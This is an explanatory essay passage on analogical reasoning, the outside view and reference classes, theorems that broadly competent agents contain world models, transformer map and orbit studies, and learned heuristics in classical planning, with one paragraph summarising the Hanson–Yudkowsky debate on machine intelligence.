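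The students without the hint remembered the story just as well as the others, but 12 of the 15 said it had not occurred to them to use it. In another experiment, where students had only the fortress story to remember, 43% solved the puzzle before the hint and 76% had solved it by the end. Starting on the puzzle before reading the story made no difference. Pedone (2001) reports that, across this line of research, about 10% of people find the solution with no story, about 30% with a very dissimilar story but no hint, and roughly another 50% once they get the hint.

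So most people could use the analogy but did not notice it without a hint. The hint prompted them to look for a connection but did not explain how the fortress resembled the tumour. A student with three stories in memory could try each one. As Gick and Holyoak point out, somebody with thousands of memories cannot, so being told to draw on experience would presumably help much less outside a laboratory. The experiments also used small groups of students and a single puzzle.

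An analogy can also do harm. In an early experiment, ten students read a version in which the general digs a tunnel under the mines. Eight of them then proposed operating or inserting a tube, although the puzzle rules out surgery, compared with five of the ten students who had read no story. In a larger experiment, 28% of the students without a story suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 2% of those who had read the original fortress story. Having one good idea seems to have kept the students who read the story from looking for others.

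People can also be swayed by irrelevant similarities. Gavetti, Levinthal and Rivkin (2005), in *Strategy Making in Novel and Complex Worlds*, describe an experiment by the psychologist Thomas Gilovich. Students of international conflict advised on an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small democracy. Some read that refugees were fleeing in boxcars and that the briefing took place in Winston Churchill Hall. Others read about refugees in small boats and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the American secretary of state during the Vietnam War. The first group was more likely to recommend force. Yet when Gilovich asked how similar the crisis was to the Second World War and to Vietnam, both groups gave the same answers. They seem not to have realized that the details had influenced them.

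*Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*, a 2026 study, had people and language models choose between the radiation story and a story about dolphins that illustrated survivorship bias, the mistake of judging only by the cases that survived to be counted. Each of the 199 business students faced either a problem about supplying a factory, which called for splitting and converging, or one about staff training, which called for spotting survivorship bias.

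Of the 107 students who got no hint, 91 missed the story that would have helped. The group claimed 20 times to have used a story, and it was the right one 16 times. By contrast, eight language models almost never missed the right story when given a hint, but they often applied the wrong one as well. One recurring mistake was to reason from the splitting of the beam that each department should have its own training programme, which sounds sensible but has nothing to do with survivorship bias.

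The claim that people rarely misapply analogies rests on those 20 uses, and for the radiation story alone, people were wrong four times out of seven. The models were also older, released between 2023 and 2025. Even so, those that reason step by step came close to human precision when they had a hint, and they solved far more of the problems than the students did. The conclusion that will probably last is that finding candidate analogies and rejecting bad ones are separate skills, and a person or a machine can be good at only one of them.

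### Copying another industry's strategy

Business has famous examples of analogies that worked and analogies that failed. Thomas Stemberg, who had worked in supermarkets, founded the office-supply chain Staples after asking himself whether he could create a Toys "R" Us for office supplies. Toys "R" Us had itself copied supermarkets. The energy company Enron made a fortune trading gas and electricity, then tried to trade internet capacity because that market looked similar, with fragmented demand, opaque prices and expensive distribution networks. The venture was a disaster. The technology for trading capacity was unproven, telephone companies resented Enron, and capacity did not suit standard contracts.

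Such stories can't show how often analogies work, because people tend to hear about the ones that worked. Gavetti and colleagues therefore built a simulation of firms entering an unfamiliar industry. In the main version, each firm makes nine yes/no decisions, grouped into three broad policies, and its performance depends on how the decisions combine. Every industry has four visible features, which could stand for things like how hard it is for customers to switch suppliers. Three of the features affect which decisions improve performance, and the fourth has no effect.

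A firm that uses analogy picks a familiar industry that resembles its own in the features it considers important. It copies the policies that worked there, then tries to improve its decisions one at a time. Gavetti and colleagues compared such firms with firms that started from random policies and improved them in the same way. The firms that looked at all three relevant features did best, both at first and in the long run. Even firms that looked only at the irrelevant feature did better than those that started from random policies, because the industry they copied often happened to share some of the relevant features.

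In that comparison, no firm could abandon the policies it started with, so a good start was especially valuable. When Gavetti and colleagues let firms change their policies, those that had looked at the wrong features gained a lot, while those that had looked at the right ones gained nothing because they were already in a good position. A firm that stuck to a poor analogy typically did worse than one that used no analogy and was free to change everything.

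Firms' results kept improving as they gained experience of more industries, but deeper experience of each industry soon stopped helping. Firms that had explored a quarter of the options in every familiar industry did about as well as firms that had explored them all. Neither kind of experience helped much if the firm looked at the wrong features. Analogy was most useful when decisions about one policy strongly affected the results of decisions about another, because a firm that started badly then couldn't correct its position one step at a time.

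The simulation favours analogy because every new industry has a twin that differs from it only in the fourth feature, which doesn't affect performance. A firm that knows all the other industries and looks at the right features always finds the twin. The other three features have two values each, so there are effectively only eight kinds of industry. The results show how valuable it is to recognise a match when one exists, but not how often real industries have one.

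### Which past cases count

People can also use many past cases at once. In the 1970s Kahneman was on a team writing a school textbook on decision-making. The team expected to finish in about two years. One member, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. The book took eight years to finish. Kahneman and the psychologist Amos Tversky called an estimate based on the details of a case "the inside view" and an estimate based on how similar cases turned out "the outside view".

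The expert had also guessed about two years before somebody asked him about the other teams. Like the students with the tumour puzzle, he had the relevant knowledge but did not think to use it. The outside view is a good remedy for this kind of optimism because people planning a project rarely foresee illness, quarrels and changes of mind, but the record of past projects includes them.

But every case belongs to many classes, and the base rate (how often an outcome occurred) can be different in each. The logician John Venn pointed out this reference-class problem in the 19th century. The woman in Goma belonged both to the class of people with a fever in a malarial region and to the class of people recently exposed to a possible Ebola victim. Most people in the first class probably have malaria, but a fever in someone from the second is far more worrying. Doctors know that ebolaviruses can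 spread through contact with the dead, so they have a reason to prefer the second class even if they have hardly any statistics for it.

Without a reason to prefer one class of past cases, it is hard to know how narrow the class should be. Suppose an engineer is estimating the chance that a new railway bridge will be late. Of 1,000 bridges on record, 30% were late, but among the 40 railway bridges in that group, the figure was 50%. Her own firm has built four railway bridges, and none was late. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, which here is probably the 40 railway bridges. But he did not settle how many cases make statistics reliable, and it would be strange to ignore her firm's record completely.

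She could blend the two. If she counts the 50% figure as ten extra cases, she has five late bridges out of 14, or 36%. If she counts it as 100, she has 50 out of 104, or 48%. The right weight depends on how much firms differ, which she would have to learn from other firms' records. The broad and narrow classes are like the hospital's simple and flexible rules, respectively.

She also can't solve this by adding conditions until only bridges just like hers remain. If each condition excludes half of the remaining cases, 1,000 bridges shrink to about 31 after five conditions and about one after ten. Lorenz failed for the same reason, except that each of his factors had ten values instead of two.

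Forecasters must also choose how to measure similarity, and the past cases they select may not give a clear answer. In 2014 forecasters were trying to predict whether an El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, would develop that winter. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren’t the Key to Predicting the Current Case* identifies the six years since 1950 when sea temperatures in one region were most like those of 2014. An El Niño followed in three of the six. The post compares 13 months of temperatures and gives the most weight to recent ones. Weighting the months differently, or comparing maps of the whole ocean, might have produced a different set of years. According to the post, forecasters disagree about which criteria to use, and the best models gave a narrower range of outcomes than the six years did.

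In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about a case with far fewer precedents: what would happen if machines came to match human intelligence. Hanson took the outside view, comparing it with past accelerations in economic growth, such as those that came with farming and industry. Each made growth many times faster, but no small group ended up with most of the gains. He expected the next acceleration to be similar, with the world economy doubling in weeks or months and many parties sharing in the growth.

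Yudkowsky replied that the class left out the most important difference. Human brains of much the same design did the inventing in every earlier acceleration, but a machine might redesign the thing that does the inventing. He accepted the outside view for questions like when a student will finish an essay, because a student writes each essay in much the same way as the last. He thought the outside view fails when a new process produces the outcome, and that people then have to reason from causes.

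Hanson answered that a causal account is also a generalisation from past cases, and that people should trust its concepts only if those concepts have already worked on many familiar cases. This is a serious objection, because almost anyone can find reasons why their own case is special, as the textbook team surely could have. But Hanson's choice of class also depended on a judgement about causes. He could have chosen new inventions, most of which hardly affect growth, or the arrival of a more intelligent species, which has often gone badly for the others. The two sides can go on proposing classes indefinitely, which has been nicknamed "reference class tennis".

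With 1,000 bridges on record, the engineer could test her classes on cases she had set aside, as a hospital can test its rules. Nobody can do this with the great accelerations in growth, because there have been only a few and they share many features, any of which might be the one that mattered.

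## Whether broad competence requires a model of the world

Yudkowsky wanted people to reason from causes when precedents run out. They can do this without certainty if they have a partial model, like the one that lets the guide find another way to Larissa. A world model is an internal representation that an agent can use to predict the results of its actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for many different things, and that such a model needs to capture only the properties of reality that matter for its purpose. A street map for drivers, for example, can leave out the colour of the houses.

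Some theorists think that any agent that does well at enough different tasks must have a world model. If they are right, a collection of heuristics can do well at only a limited range of tasks unless it amounts to a world model itself.

### Learning the walls of a maze

The usual way to solve a maze is to try a path, keep going if it seems to lead closer to the exit, and turn back at dead ends. John Wentworth, in *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments*, calls this a black-box method because it works without any insight into the maze's structure. The alternative is to look for a long chain of walls with only one gap. Every shortest path from one side to the other must go through that gap. Wentworth calls this kind of insight a gears-level model because it describes some of the system's internal parts.

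Finding the chain of walls saves time only for someone who needs enough routes. Suppose it takes 30 minutes and cuts the time to find each route from ten minutes to four. Someone who needs only one route would lose 24 minutes, while someone who needs five would break even and save six minutes on each route after that.

Wentworth also describes an experiment in which people moved weights around on a wheel to make it roll down a ramp as fast as possible. They often found the best settings by trial and error but hardly got better at predicting how other settings would perform. On a different ramp, they might have had to start again, whereas someone who had worked out the physics could have recalculated the best settings.

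A practice can be worth keeping even when nobody knows why it works. Without understanding the chemistry, Indigenous South Americans made manioc, a plant that contains cyanide, safe to eat through elaborate steps with no obvious purpose. The Portuguese took the plant to Africa without the steps, and people who ate a lot of it slowly fell ill. But knowing about the cyanide also lets people test a new cooking method or breed safer plants, which they could not do from the tradition alone.

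One reader objected that Wentworth sees a trade-off because he looks only at cases where both approaches are practical, and that nobody would design a calculator by wiring up transistors at random. But engineers do use black-box optimisers to design arithmetic circuits, so the two approaches compete even there. Engineers can also combine the approaches by starting the optimiser from a design worked out from principles.

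Another reader pointed out that every model is a black box at some level. Someone with an equation for the rolling wheel, for instance, takes the underlying laws of physics as given. Wentworth accepts that a model's smallest parts are always black boxes, but he sees a big difference between a model with no parts and one with even two. That seems right, though his claim that gears-level knowledge tends to be permanent is too optimistic. For example, if someone knocks a second hole in the chain of walls, a person who relies on the first gap will miss shorter routes.

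### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem with the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does for a room. If the slogan were true in its ordinary sense, nobody could control anything well without a model of it.

Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the theorem technically shows only that there is a best regulator whose action is a fixed function of the system's state. That function can be trivial. Suppose a farmer wants to keep the water in a tank at two metres, and the tank has an overflow pipe at that height. If the tap supplies more water than the cows drink, he can leave it fully open all day. His action is then the same in every state, which is a fixed function, so he counts as a model of the tank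 by the theorem's standard, even if all he knows about the tank is that leaving the tap open works.

The farmer has only one goal in one environment. Newer theorems make the slogan more precise by assuming that the agent succeeds much more widely.

### Doing well after the environment changes

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases an agent learned from and the cases it now faces. For example, a doctor might move to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. She knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients to see what works. Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent makes good decisions after every shift in a very large set, its decisions contain a causal model of the environment, a description of what affects what and how strongly.

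A simple case shows how decisions can reveal such facts. Suppose the doctor must give a drug to everyone on a ward or to nobody. The drug helps each infected patient as much as it harms each healthy one, so she should give it if more than half are infected. An observer who doesn't know how many are infected can ask what she would do if an earlier treatment had cured a random share of them. If she is a perfect decision-maker, and would stop giving the drug once that share reached 37.5%, the remaining 62.5% of infected patients must make up half the ward. This means 80% of the ward is infected. By asking about changes to other things, such as the patients' temperatures, the observer can also work out what causes what.

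The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The agent makes a single decision, which affects how well it does but doesn't change the environment.
- The best decision depends on the environment's probabilities.
- The agent does well after any change that fixes one of the environment's variables or alters it by a rule that ignores the others, and after any random mixture of such changes.
- The environment isn't one of a few very finely balanced exceptions.

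If the agent always decides perfectly, the observer can recover the causal model exactly. If its decisions are slightly worse than perfect, the recovered model contains errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall, and it may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an agent with a good causal model has enough information to decide well after such changes.

The third assumption is demanding, since no real doctor copes with every possible change to everything that matters. Richens and Everitt expect that coping with fewer changes implies a less complete causal model, but they didn't prove it. Their claim that the agent has "learned a causal model" means only that its decisions contain the same information as one. A doctor who looked up every decision in a gigantic book would count as having learned a causal model, provided the book was right about every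 change.

### Reading probabilities from an agent's choices

An agent can also face new goals while the environment stays the same. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, and that the agent can always see the current state and can get from any state to any other. Each action has a fixed probability of leading from one state to another, and the agent chooses its actions without randomness.

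A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a robot might have to clean the kitchen, then clean the living room, then return to its charger. The agent must be able to handle goals with up to *n* sub-goals. Its chance of achieving each one must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. Then anybody who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can estimate each transition probability *P* with an error of at most

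√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose an action has a 50% chance of a given result and the agent's failure rate is 10%. If the agent can handle goals with 101 sub-goals, the error in the estimate of that chance is at most about 7.5 percentage points. With 10,001 sub-goals, it is at most 0.75 points.

The estimate comes from offering the agent a choice of bets. Suppose a robot's door sometimes sticks, and an observer wants to know how often a push opens it. The observer tells the robot to push the door 100 times and to bet beforehand on whether it will open at most *r* times or more than *r* times. The robot's first action shows its bet. The observer repeats this for every value of *r* from 0 upwards. A perfect robot bets on "more than *r*" while *r* is small and switches once "at most *r*" becomes more likely. If it switches at 70, a push opens the door about 70% of the time. A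 less competent robot may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

An agent that pursues only one-step goals doesn't need this knowledge. If its goal is to have a door open after its next action, it only has to know which action is more likely to open the door. It will push rather than pull whether the chances of success are 90% and 60% or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of such an agent give no useful bounds on any transition probability.

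This may help explain how the gaze heuristic works. Catching a ball takes many steps, but a player who keeps the angle of her gaze constant turns the catch into a series of immediate tasks. The rule serves only that goal, though, and wouldn't help her throw the ball back.

The theorem also allows a competent agent to know very little about rare events. If a result of an action has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the formula with 101 sub-goals and a 10% failure rate permits an error of almost 5 in 1,000. So an agent could meet the standard while treating that result as impossible, or as several times more likely than it is.

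Richens and colleagues tested their method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals however much they trained it, so it didn't meet the theorem's conditions. They still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

They conclude that an agent cannot learn to handle a wide range of long tasks without learning a world model. This does not establish how the agent stores the information or whether it uses it to plan. In their test environment, a model would consist of 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities. An agent could instead memorise a separate answer for each bet, but with about 100 bets per probability, it would need some 200,000 answers. A large enough collection of rules can hold the same information as a model, but very inefficiently.

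The conclusion also implies that if no agent can learn how an environment responds to actions, no agent is guaranteed to succeed at long tasks there, whether it uses heuristics or elaborate plans. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent there would have to learn as it goes.

### When the agent sees only part of the world

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent sees everything relevant, which doctors and investors rarely do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that see only part of the world and may act at random. The agent's failure rate must be below 50%, because an agent that tossed a coin for every bet would reveal nothing.

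The extended theorem holds even for an agent that observes nothing. A blindfolded robot with unlimited time can wander at random until it has pushed the door 100 times. Its only important decision is its initial bet, and to bet well it must know how often the door opens. The result depends on defining goals by what actually happens, so the robot may win without ever finding out. If the goals concern only what the robot observes, a robot that always observes the same thing can perform perfectly without knowing anything about the world. Cifuentes notes that the result might also fail if speed mattered.

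*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) studies goals that do concern observations. The agent bets on whether a series of actions would lead to a particular observation. Suppose the chance of that observation is always either 80% or 20%. An agent that always bets on the more likely outcome wins 80% of its bets, so one that wins 76% must bet on the less likely outcome only one time in 15. Good results therefore require good predictions, at least where the chance isn't close to 50%.

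Good results also require memory. Suppose two patients have the same fever today, but one recently travelled with the body of a possible Ebola victim. A test would be positive for 80% of patients with that history and 20% of those without it. If both kinds of patient are equally common, a doctor who forgets their histories has to make the same bet on every test result and wins only half her bets.

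However, good predictions don't require knowing the hidden mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce the same observations. Nayebi also proved that even perfect bets may show only whether each probability is above or below 50%. To recover the probability itself, an observer has to offer the agent bets at many different odds. So in an opaque environment, competence requires the agent to remember past observations and predict future ones, but not to know their underlying causes.

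### A taxi network that loses its place

Experiments on neural networks at first seemed to show impressive competence without any coherent model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride was a list of the start, the destination and the direction of each move, such as north or south-east. The training data included no map, yet when a network trained on shortest routes had to connect two places that had not been paired in its training data, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible.

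Vafa and colleagues then forced the network to take detours. A driver with a street map would have found another way, but the network often failed to. With a 1% chance of a detour at each move, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to about two thirds. With a 10% chance, it fell below one in ten.

The network's nearly perfect record at choosing legal moves was weak evidence that it had a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate why with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop disks into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random doesn't keep track of the board, but more than 99% of its moves are legal because columns are rarely full.

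They also trained a network on random walks through the city. It handled detours much better, but when they drew the map its routes implied, some streets ran in impossible directions and others needed flyovers. They concluded that the network was far from recovering the real map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a highly accurate map inside that network. For 99.6% of the intersections, they could tell from the network's internal activity when the taxi was there at least 90% of the time. They then altered the activity as if the taxi had jumped to another intersection. In 93% of 200 test cases, the network made the correct next move from the new location, so it was using the map. It also had something like a compass that tracked the direction of the destination.

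The network's mistakes came mostly from losing track of its position. It represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activity, and it can confuse one with another when the signal for the right one is weak. This happened especially late in long rides that were still far from their destination, a situation that was very rare in training. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every move, success in a severe detour test rose from 63% to 72%.

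Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections from the activity of the network trained on shortest routes, and that network failed every ride in their detour test. It represented direction but little of the street layout. The wandering network was larger and was trained on more rides, but size doesn't seem to explain the difference. A network of the same size trained on slightly varied shortest routes did almost as badly, while a smaller one trained on random wanderings did well. Training on shortest routes does little to teach a network about streets that a sensible driver avoids, and a detour may lead down those streets.

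### Predicting orbits without knowing the forces

In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, and his laws also applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network could go from predicting orbits to learning Newton's laws on its own. They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and it accurately predicted orbits in systems that were not in its training data.

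Vafa and colleagues then gave the network a small set of examples of the forces on the planets and trained it to predict the rest. A network that had learned Newton's laws should have done this easily, but this one predicted forces that were badly wrong. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for different sets of data. The network seemed to have learned a patchwork of heuristics.

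A forecaster can predict a planet's position without knowing the force on it. The force is proportional to the planet's mass, but the mass hardly affects the planet's path around a much heavier sun. Two planets can therefore follow practically the same orbit even when the force on one is ten times the force on the other.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) attributes the failure to missing assumptions in ordinary transformers. A network can learn a Newtonian model when given a few general assumptions, such as that nearby points in space are alike and that the next position depends on the recent past. How much of the past it is given also affects which model it learns, possibly because a network given a long stretch of an orbit can fit a curve to it, while one given only the last few positions has to compute the planet's acceleration. The 2025 failure is therefore better evidence about that network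 and its training than about what learning from data can achieve.

### How the theorems and the experiments can both be right

The theorems show that an agent that succeeds broadly has a model. The shortest-route network succeeded only at a narrow task, so the theorems don't imply that it had a model. A commuter who always drives the same way to work can also manage without a map, unless the road is closed. Predicting orbits didn't test whether the other network knew the forces. As Nayebi points out, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent makes distinctions that its goals never test.

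The wandering network had a map and still made mistakes, which is also consistent with the theorems. The theorems show that broad success requires a model, but an agent can have an accurate model and use it badly. Richens and colleagues mention an agent that has learned how its world works but makes errors in planning. Their method might miss that agent's knowledge because it relies only on behavior, whereas Beckmann and colleagues found the map by examining the inside of the network.

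It is therefore risky to infer that an agent has a world model from good results on familiar tasks, or that it lacks one from bad results on unfamiliar tasks. The theorems also don't much help someone decide whether to trust an agent with a new task, because they assume that it already copes with nearly all tasks. A taxi company, for example, can't use them to find out whether its network will cope with tomorrow's road closures. It could test the network by closing some streets in a simulation, though tomorrow's closures might differ from the simulated ones.

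## Evidence from planning: how far learned heuristics carry

Unlike the taxi company, researchers who study planning puzzles know how their tests differ from the training cases, because they design the differences. They train a program on puzzles with a few blocks and test it on puzzles with hundreds. In other tests, they add a second locked door or switch to a puzzle with different rules.

### Searching for a plan and acting without one

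In another block puzzle, block 3 sits on block 2, which sits on block 1, and the goal is to have block 1 on block 2. The planner may again move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. It can reach the goal in three moves by putting block 3 on the table, then block 2 on the table, then block 1 on block 2.

A program can find this plan by search. It lists every state one move away, then every state one move from those, and so on until it reaches the goal. Three blocks allow only 13 arrangements, but ten allow almost 59 million, so a search needs guidance. In planning, a heuristic is usually an estimate of how many moves remain, and the search looks first at states where the estimate is low.

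A policy picks an action in each state and carries it out without looking ahead. For example, one policy for stacking blocks is to put every block on the table and then build from the bottom up. Policies are fast, but they can't backtrack after a mistake. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them, so one push into a corner may make the puzzle unsolvable. A search would abandon that sequence of moves and try another.

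### A guess inside a guarantee

A* (pronounced "A star"), a search method from 1968, gives each state *n* a score:

f(*n*) = g(*n*) + h(*n*)

Here g is the cost of reaching the state and h is the heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost. A* always continues from the state with the lowest score. If h never overestimates, the plan it returns is optimal, meaning no plan has a lower cost. To see why, suppose A* is about to return a plan that costs 10 when one that costs 9 exists.

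1. A* has reached some state on the cheaper plan but has not yet continued from it.
2. The cost of getting to that state plus the true remaining cost is 9.
3. The estimate is no higher than the true remaining cost, so the state's score is at most 9.
4. A* continues from the lowest score, so it would have chosen this state before returning a plan that costs 10.

The argument works for any two costs, as long as A* reconsiders a state when it finds a cheaper way there. It also works for very poor heuristics, such as an estimate of zero everywhere, which never overestimates and only makes the search slower. Overestimates break the guarantee. If reaching a state on the cheaper plan costs 4 and finishing from there costs 5, but the heuristic estimates the remaining cost as 7, the state's score is 11 rather than 9, and A* returns the worse plan.

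Simplifying the problem produces safe estimates. If the planner ignores block 3 in the example, block 2 sits on block 1 and the puzzle takes two moves. Removing block 3's moves from any plan for the real puzzle leaves a plan for the simplified one, so the simplified puzzle can never need more moves. In *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning*, Phung, Drexler and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs that select which facts to keep for seven domains (families of problems with the same rules). The estimates are safe whatever a program keeps, so a bad choice wastes time but can't make the plan worse. In at least four of the domains, A* solved at least as many test problems with these estimates as with the best of five rival methods.

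Most learned heuristics sometimes overestimate, so they don't guarantee an optimal plan. A search that would eventually examine every reachable state will still find a plan if one exists, and that plan will follow the stated rules. Like the proof about the warehouse cart, these guarantees hold only if the stated rules match the real world.

### Adapting an old plan

Adapting the plan from a similar problem does not always take less work than planning from scratch. In 1995 Bernhard Nebel and Jana Koehler showed that, in the worst case, it is no easier when the planner must keep as much of the old plan as possible, as *Parameterized Complexity Results for Plan Reuse* (2013) recounts. *On the Complexity of Case-Based Planning* proves that adapting a plan can be as hard as starting from scratch even without that requirement.

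Suppose a courier plans to fly to an island by helicopter, but the helicopter breaks down. She now has to work out a route by train and ferry, and her old plan doesn't help. We can put any planning problem in this form by adding an action that reaches the goal in one step and then removing it. A method that quickly adapted every old plan would therefore solve every planning problem quickly, which Bylander's result makes very unlikely.

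The courier's two problems differ in a single fact. *The Complexity of Modified Instances* proves that when one starting fact becomes false, deciding whether any plan remains can be NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The number of differences between two cases is therefore a poor guide to how much of an old solution will survive. If the courier's route had used forty streets and one had closed, a short detour would probably have been enough.

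These are worst cases, and reusing plans can still work well in practice. *On the Complexity of Case-Based Planning* cites a result of Bylander's that changing a plan is easier on average than making one, provided the two problems are similar. As with the students and the tumour puzzle, the obstacle is often finding out how the problems correspond. Eight blocks in an old problem can be matched to eight in a new one in 40,320 ways. *Case-Based Merging Techniques in OAKPLAN* (2013) reports that in Nebel and Koehler's tests with up to eight blocks, matching the problems took more computation than adapting the plan. OAKPLAN, a later system with a better matching method, did well on problems with up to 140 blocks and a library of more than ten thousand old plans.

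### Larger problems of the same kind

A learned heuristic distils many old plans into a network that scores new states, rather than storing the plans themselves. In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026) trained such networks from scratch, one for each domain. Each network guided a search, they adjusted it to fit what the search found, and the improved network guided the next search. After 12 hours of training, they tested each network on much larger problems.

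In the blocks domain, the training puzzles had at most 29 blocks and the test puzzles had up to 488. The network solved all 90 test puzzles when used as a policy, without any search. LAMA, a well-known classical planner that needs no training, solved 61% of them. The network did less well in other domains.

| Domain | Network as policy | Network guiding search | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 100% | 79% | 61% |
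| Lifts (Miconic) | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Transport | 73% | 57% | 77% |
| Satellites | 61% | 33% | 100% |
| Planetary rovers | 24% | 11% | 79% |
| Sokoban | 14% | 32% | 44% |

The size of the jump from training to test problems doesn't explain the differences. Block puzzles have a simple strategy that works for any number of blocks, and once a network finds it, there is little more to learn. Nobody knows such a strategy for Sokoban, where networks trained on grids 11 squares wide were tested on grids up to 99 wide. Aichmüller and colleagues attribute the results for satellites and rovers to the type of network, which can't represent some distinctions those domains require, however much it trains on small problems.

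Oddly, adding search made the blocks result worse, partly because the many available actions used up the search's budget. The other reason is that A* depends on the size of the network's distance estimates, while a policy depends only on their order. If the estimates on large problems are all half the true distance, a policy still chooses correctly because the best action still has the lowest estimate. In A*, each correct step adds one to the path length so far but lowers the estimate by only 0.5. The sum of the two therefore rises along the right path, and the search keeps going back to earlier states. On unfamiliar problems, the network still ranked actions fairly well after its distance estimates had gone wrong.

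The method also needs some early success to learn from. On a sliding puzzle with 24 tiles, the search solved none of the training problems, and the network later failed every test.

Other Sokoban experiments changed the puzzle less. *Solving Sokoban using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Landmarks* (2025) trained a policy on puzzles with four boxes and tested it, without search, on grids of the same size with one to nine boxes. It solved 94% of the puzzles with one box and between 73% and 82% of those with two to nine, with no decline across that range. The policy took about 100 steps, but the puzzles may have been easy, since the program that generated them needed only about 20 for most.

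How a system produces its answer can matter as much as what it trained on. *ViDecide* (2026) tested models that solve puzzles by generating videos of the solutions. The models were trained on Sokoban with up to three boxes and on FlowFree, a dot-connecting puzzle, on boards up to 8×8. Models that generated all the frames together solved almost none of the larger puzzles. Models that generated each frame from the ones before it solved 32–51% of them, and extra training on their own videos raised this to 38–74%.

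### One more key

Changing a puzzle's structure requires the network to combine what it has seen in a new way, whereas making the puzzle larger only repeats it. *Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals* (Tuero, Buro and Lelis, 2025) used a game in which the player collects a diamond and then leaves through an exit. In training, the player needed one key to reach the diamond, but the test had two locked doors, one behind the other, each with its own key.

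They compared two ways of guiding a search. One used a learned heuristic alone, in a version of A* that gives the estimate extra weight. The other used a learned policy, in some versions together with a heuristic. A policy assigns each action a probability, and multiplying these along a path gives the probability *p* of the whole path. The simplest of the policy-guided methods examines paths in order of

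(*d* + 1) / *p*

where *d* is the number of steps. The probabilities of separate paths can't add up to more than 1, so only a limited number of paths can look better than the solution. The search examines at most (*d* + 1)/*p* states before finding it. If the policy gives the right action a 99% probability at each of 70 steps, *p* is about 0.49 and the limit is 143 states. At 90% per step, the limit is about 113,000. A good guess thus comes with a guarantee about how long the search will take, although nobody can calculate the limit for a new puzzle before solving it.

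All four policy-guided searches solved all 100 two-key puzzles. The solutions had about 70 steps, and the best of the searches examined only 71 states on average, so its policy was choosing correctly almost every time. The search that used only a heuristic solved 73. It had solved all 100 one-key puzzles, examining about 1,200 states for each, but it examined about 9,700 for each two-key puzzle it solved. Tuero and colleagues suggest that the heuristic had learned to estimate distances over a shorter range than the new puzzles required. That fits the blocks result, where ranking actions also carried over better than estimating distances.

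The test is mild, because keys and doors worked as before and the player only had to use them twice. Every method also used search to catch its mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show what the policies could do without it.

Aichmüller and colleagues tested a bigger change in PushWorld, a relative of Sokoban with odd-shaped objects. They trained a network on computer-generated puzzles and tested it on puzzles designed by people, which had larger and more varied shapes. Without search, the network solved 93 of 200 new computer-generated puzzles but only 5 of 63 designed by people. With search, it solved all 200 and 48 of the 63. LAMA solved 60 of the 63 but examined about 30 times as many states. The learned heuristic was still useful on the unfamiliar shapes, but it was no longer accurate enough to use without search.

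Search can correct a poor guess only if it can try alternatives. *Hybrid Search for Efficient Planning with Completeness Guarantees* (2023) tested networks trained on four-box Sokoban puzzles on puzzles with six boxes. A search limited to the intermediate goals that the network suggested soon stopped making progress. When the search could also try ordinary moves, which guaranteed that it would eventually find a solution if one existed, it solved almost all the puzzles.

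### Domains the network has never seen

Aichmüller and colleagues had to leave out five PushWorld puzzles that involved a kind of fact that never occurred in training, because the network had no input for it. Most learned policies have this limitation. For example, a network trained on blocks can't even attempt a problem about lifts.

*GADAR* (Mangannavar, Dugar and Tadepalli, 2026) removed the obstacle by describing each action and fact by its role instead of its name. The network receives a diagram of which actions need, produce or destroy each fact. Picking up a ball and putting it down in another room then looks much like letting a passenger into a lift and out on another floor, so a network can learn the pattern from one task and use it on the other.

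The policy learned from seven domains and then, without search, attempted large problems from an eighth. Each of the eight domains was held out once. On average, the policy solved 22.6% of the problems from the unfamiliar domain, compared with 3.3% for choosing allowed actions at random. A network that kept the names solved none. On domains included in its training, the policy solved 58.3%.

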